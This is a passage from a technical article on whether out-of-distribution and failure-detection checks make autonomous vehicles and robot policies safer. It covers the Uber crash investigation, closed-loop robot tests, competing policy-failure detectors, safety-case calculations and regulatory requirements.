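The human backup failed too. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down about 6 s before the impact and back up about 1 s before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 s to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The alert came 0.2 s before impact, but earlier in the same trip the operator had taken 3 s to assume control when the system signaled that it was disengaging. The investigators also blame Uber's weak supervision, and note that people are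 very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails.

It is unclear whether a prediction-time check would have helped, because the investigation didn't establish that the input was OOD. Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. A person pushing a bicycle at night may have been rare in the training data, but a check that examines one input at a time could have accepted each classification as normal.

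The changing classifications were a clearer warning. A check for inconsistency over time might have flagged them by 2.6 s before impact, when the vehicle was about 50 m away. The vehicle could then have stopped by braking at roughly 4 m/s², well within its limit. But the controller would have had to slow down for an object it couldn't identify. If it had waited the same one second before acting on the flag, or had only alerted a distracted operator, much of the benefit would have been lost.

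A check also couldn't have restored the tracking history or made the system account for pedestrians crossing mid-block. After the crash, Uber addressed both problems, removed the delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking active. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software classified the pedestrian correctly and began braking more than 4 s before the time of the original impact.

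## What evidence shows that these checks make working systems safer?

A prediction-time check makes a system safer if the system has fewer or less serious accidents with the check than without it. Researchers rarely measure this directly. There are three kinds of published evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What it measures | How much exists |
|---|---|---|
| Detection scores | How well a check sorts recorded inputs or runs | Most published results |
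| Closed-loop tests | What happens when the flag changes what the system does | A small number, mostly in simulators and laboratories |
| Deployment records | Accidents and interventions in ordinary use | Many for whole vehicles, apparently none that isolate a check |

Detection scores don't show whether the alarm comes in time, whether the fallback works or how much harm false alarms do. Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that treat "out-of-distribution" (OOD) as another word for "unsafe" and a detector's accuracy as its level of safety. A detector that is right 99% of the time may still fail in the cases that lead to serious accidents. They add that most research examines how OOD inputs affect the network, not how the effects spread through the rest of the system. Even the runway experiment, which expressed its results as safety gain, used recorded images, so its flags never changed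 how an aircraft flew.

### Tests that connect the alarm to the controls

In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) studied a system in which the OOD detector shares an onboard computer with the network that decides whether to brake. Giving the detector more time can make it more accurate, but leaves less time for the braking decision. Their method chooses the settings of both together to minimise risk, which combines how often failures occur with how severe they are. For a camera-based braking system, this cut the estimated risk by 42.3% compared with the baseline system, with equivalent use of the hardware. This figure was calculated with a risk model, so it depends on the severities used in the model and is not a count of avoided collisions.

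*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a test on a real robot arm. A vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, controlled the arm. The arm paused whenever the Mahalanobis distance between the network's current internal state and its states in successful runs exceeded a threshold.

In trials near the edge of its workspace, the arm triggered its built-in protective stop in all 20 runs without the check and in 4 of 20 with it. The check halted the other 16 runs before the arm reached the region where it failed. With so few trials, the true share of early halts could be from about 56% to 94%. The harm avoided was mild, because the arm's own safety controller would have stopped it anyway. The team designed the trials to provoke this one failure, so they don't measure how often the check would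 halt a run that was going well.

Lyu and colleagues also tried a response that doesn't stop the robot. The policy proposed ten candidate movements, a second model predicted how far each would depart from a human demonstration, and the robot carried out the one with the smallest predicted departure. Over 300 simulated runs, this raised the success rate from 56% to 73%. Averaging the ten candidates gave 66%, so more than half of the gain did not require estimating reliability. Task success is not the same as safety, but using the predictions improved the robot's performance without losing any runs to false alarms.

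Latent safety filters make the check part of choosing an action. They use a world model, a network that compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how each action would change that state. The filter identifies the states from which the robot could no longer avoid a failure, then replaces any command that would lead to one of those states. This resembles the switching test in Simplex, except that the filter learns the dangerous states from images.

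The world model can make confident but wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) measure disagreement among several predictors and use conformal prediction to set a threshold for it. The filter treats any state above the threshold as a failure, so it can steer the robot away before it gets there. In simulation and on a real arm, the filter detected unsafe situations in advance and proposed safe, familiar actions. The robot will also avoid unfamiliar states that are harmless, which may prevent it from finishing some tasks.

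Other closed-loop results are mixed. Sinha and colleagues' drone diverted to a safe site in each of the few scenarios they staged. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weighed needless interventions against the failures avoided, and in their main tests no monitor did better than never intervening. A trial that contains only failures, like the one at the edge of the workspace, can't reveal needless interventions.

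### Failure detection for robot policies

The newest checks monitor robot policies, the networks that choose a robot's movements. Many current policies produce several movements at a time, called a chunk. Researchers compare the checks by how well they predict which runs will fail. In the comparisons that follow, an alarm counted only as a prediction and did not stop the robot.

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the policy's internal features, using runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. It labels every step of a failed run "failure". *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* objects that this mislabels many normal movements. For example, a robot may pick up a carrot correctly and fail only when putting it in the bowl.

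FIPER, also from 2025, needs only successful runs and combines two scores. One comes from a small network that learns to imitate a fixed random network on familiar observations, so a large imitation error suggests that an observation is unfamiliar. The other measures how widely the policy's movements vary when it generates them repeatedly from the same observation, and this repetition takes time.

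Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, avoid both labelled failures and repeated sampling. A flow-matching policy starts from random noise and turns it into a chunk of movements in $T$ small steps. The network sets a velocity $v_t$ for each step. If only one chunk fits the scene, the ideal path from noise to movement is a straight line at constant speed. If several chunks fit, or the scene is unfamiliar, the path tends to bend. Their score, accel, adds up the changes in velocity and divides by the average speed:

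$$\text{accel} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert v_t - v_{t-1} \rVert}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert v_t \rVert}$$

Three steps with velocity (1, 0) give a score of 0. Velocities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) give 2.83, because the velocity changes by 1.41 twice and the average speed is 1. A CUSUM then accumulates the scores over the run.

Two teams have compared these checks and got opposite results. The table shows the share of failures each check detected in Rao and colleagues' tests, at a target false alarm rate of 10%, and average balanced accuracy on three real-robot tasks in *ReAP*, where guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows the time per check in *ReAP*, including the policy's own 67 ms for checks that depend on the policy.

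| Check | Failures detected, nine settings | Failures detected, real robot only | Balanced accuracy, *ReAP* | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 67 ms |
| FIPER | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 225 ms |
| accel | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 88 ms |

Accel leads in one comparison and performs close to chance in the other. Part of the reason may be that Rao and colleagues gave SAFE only three successful and three failed training runs on the real robot, to imitate a tight budget. The thresholds also differed. *ReAP* used time-varying thresholds, which Rao and colleagues argue work badly on long tasks because failed runs continue after every successful calibration run has ended. Each team's method had the best average in its own comparison, so an engineer would need to repeat the test on the robot they plan to use.

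In simulation, accel's median alarm came 18 to 34 chunks before the end of a failed run, depending on the policy and tasks. Those runs ended when time ran out, so the alarm could still have come after the robot's mistake. In one example, a pitcher slipped from the gripper at about the 21st chunk, and the alarm came several chunks later. That was too late to prevent the drop, though the robot could have stopped wasting time. In another test, an operator covered the camera on a robot's left wrist, and the score for that arm raised an alarm 1.2 seconds later.

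Some failures can't be detected from the path. One policy misinterpreted its instruction and turned on the wrong burner instead of turning off the correct one. Its movement was steady, so accel stayed low. The score also missed failures caused by tiny errors, such as those in pressing a small microwave button.

### Coherent Moment Propagation and ensembles

*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoMP, a method meant to get the benefit of an ensemble from a single trained flow-matching policy. It fits a Laplace approximation to the policy's last layer and calculates how uncertainty in that layer's weights would change the final movements.

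An earlier method of this kind, BayesDiff, underestimates the uncertainty because it treats the weights as independent of the path they produce. In a simplified case, each of $T$ steps contributes $1/T$ of an error with variance $\sigma^2$. The weights in a real network stay the same at every step, so the contributions add up and the total variance is $\sigma^2$. If the error were instead drawn afresh at each step, the contributions would partly cancel and the variance would be only $\sigma^2/T$. With ten steps, the estimate would be a tenth of the true variance, and with more steps the policy would look even more certain. CoMP accounts for the dependence between weights and path. In tests on three simulated tasks, BayesDiff recovered 6% to 23% of the reference variance, while CoMP came within 0.2% of it.

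Accurate variance helped less with detecting failures. On nine simulated tasks from the LIBERO-90 benchmark, the better version of CoMP classified 79% of runs correctly and raised its alarms at about 47% of the maximum run length on average. This was the best result among the checks that need no retraining. On three other simulated tasks, CoMP only matched the best of those checks, and ensembles of two separately trained policies did better.

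CoMP's advantage over an ensemble is that it needs less storage. In the failure-detection tests, its extra data took up about 1% or less of the space used by the ensemble's parameters. In a separate test with a smaller policy, it needed 75 MB, about 6% of the 1.2 GB that a second network would have taken. But the calculation is slow, taking 1.85 seconds per decision for a larger policy on a data-centre GPU, and every comparable check took at least half a second. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues argue that the delay is acceptable where a missed failure would be worse than a slower decision. It may be acceptable for an arm that can pause, but a car at 20 m/s would travel 37 metres in 1.85 seconds. All the tests took place in simulation, and CoMP flagged runs without stopping any of them.

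### Why a good score can fail after a shift

A check's threshold must still work when conditions change. Lee and Har (2026) tested this in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They set each threshold on successful runs in familiar conditions, with a false alarm limit of 5%, and then changed the objects, their positions or the surroundings.

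In one set of tasks with new surroundings, a check based on distance to clusters of familiar features ranked the runs well, with an AUROC of 0.948. But the threshold the system would have acted on was poor, with a balanced accuracy of only 0.68. The published figures imply that the check either missed more than 60% of the failures or raised alarms in more than 60% of the successful runs.

New tasks cause a similar problem. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, a Mahalanobis check had a balanced accuracy of 0.67 on tasks it had seen and 0.51 on new ones.

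FIPER's two scores also ranked differently in simulation and on a real robot. In Lee and Har's simulated tests, the score based on varying movements had an average AUROC of 0.84, against 0.74 for the novelty score. When a real arm trained on a green cup had to pick up a black one, the novelty score reached 0.95 and the other score 0.72. The team calculated the scores for these 50 real runs afterwards from stored data.

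### Records from deployed systems

US regulators require companies to report crashes that involve automated vehicles, and California has for years published companies' reports of test drives in which automated control ended early. These records describe whole vehicles, so they don't show whether a prediction-time check raised an alarm, what would have happened without it, or how many dangerous inputs it missed. The investigation of the Uber collision is far more detailed, but it covers a single accident and did not establish that the input was OOD.

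Field evidence is stronger for automatic braking, one of the fallbacks. *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates* (Cicchino, 2017) compared US cars with and without these systems. Cars with both had about half the rate of crashes in which they struck the vehicle ahead. These systems respond to an obstacle in the car's path, not to an unfamiliar input. A similar study of OOD checks would need vehicles that differ only in whether they have the check, and these are hard to find when a company installs the same software on its whole fleet.

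Another obstacle is that dangerous inputs can be too rare to test a check quickly. Suppose a vehicle meets a dangerous unfamiliar input once every 100,000 km, and a company wants 95% confidence that its check catches at least 90% of these inputs. The check would need to catch 29 in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. That would take about 2.9 million km of driving, and someone would also have to find any dangerous inputs that the check missed. Updating the network or the check could make the result out of date.

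Companies can measure false alarms much sooner. They can run the check on ordinary journeys without letting it control anything, then count how often it would have intervened. This shows how much the check would reduce the system's availability, but not how many accidents it would prevent.

### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works out how much a runtime check can contribute to a safety case. Its example is a network that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany, with a target of missing a sign without giving a warning at most 0.2% of the time.

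If the car never leaves the intended conditions, tests on representative images are enough. With 100,000 correctly labelled images of stop signs, the network must miss fewer than 149 to meet the target with 99.99% confidence. But the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test every such case, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the network always fails outside the intended conditions. The probability of an unsafe output is then at most

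$$p_{\text{miss}}\,(1 - p_{\text{out}} - d_{\text{miss}}) + p_{\text{out}}\,(1 - d_{\text{out}})$$

Here $p_{\text{miss}}$ is the upper limit on the miss rate from testing, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the probability of being outside the intended conditions. $d_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of misses within those conditions that a runtime check catches, and $d_{\text{out}}$ is the share of outside cases that the system detects. The table shows how each element changes the miss rate that the tests may allow.

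| What the argument includes | Highest allowable miss rate |
|---|---|
| The car always stays within the intended conditions | 0.20% |
| It is outside them 0.05% of the time | 0.15% |
| A runtime check also catches 30% of misses within them | 0.21% |
| GPS also detects 49.5% of outside cases | 0.25% |

The 30% figure is cautious. In the example, the check catches 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, and 30% is the lower limit at 99.99% confidence. Engineers can calculate this limit because they have a representative sample of the network's misses. The GPS figure assumes that half of the outside cases happen abroad and that GPS detects 99% of those.

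No comparable sample exists for unforeseen inputs. Engineers can measure an OOD detector's false alarm rate on ordinary data and compare detectors on chosen sets of unfamiliar images, but neither result gives the share of unforeseen inputs that the detector will catch on the road. Kläs and colleagues therefore recommend using such detectors as a "last line of defense" but doubt that a safety case should assign them a number. In the formula, that means leaving them out of $d_{\text{out}}$.

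If the car were outside its intended conditions 0.3% of the time, and the manufacturer could not claim in its safety case that the network detects any signs there, the risk would exceed the 0.2% target even if the network never missed a sign in testing. The manufacturer would then have to limit where the car drives or add a measure whose effect it can estimate, such as GPS.

The test data need the same scrutiny. Kläs and colleagues assume that each wrong label hides a missed sign. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the network is allowed to miss fewer than 64 of the 100,000 images instead of 149.

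### What regulators and standards require

Regulators usually start from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is meant to work. An input can be inside the ODD and still be out-of-distribution, which Hodge and colleagues illustrate with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, but the network may not have learned the sign if few training images showed it. GPS could show that the car is in the wrong country, but it could not detect the rare sign.

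The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) for systems that assist or work with people. Under this guidance, applicants should design a system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution of its operational design domain, whether its outputs stay within their performance limits, and whether confidence in those outputs is high enough. The system should also record the results. The guidance doesn't prescribe a particular score or a minimum detection rate for unforeseen inputs. It isn't binding law, but in November 2025 EASA began consulting on a formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

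ISO 21448 (2022), a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system can't cope with the situation. Manufacturers are expected to search for unknown hazardous scenarios and keep watching for new ones after release. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI, including safety measures during operation. Neither sets a required detection rate for OOD inputs. The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles are more specific about the response, requiring a vehicle to detect when it is leaving its operational design domain and to be able to bring itself to a minimal-risk condition, such as a safe stop.

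The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings, though it doesn't mention OOD detection by name. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this resilience. These systems must also log events and allow human overseers to notice anomalies and interrupt operation. These duties do not apply yet. For cars and aircraft, the Act works mainly through existing vehicle and aviation laws, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.
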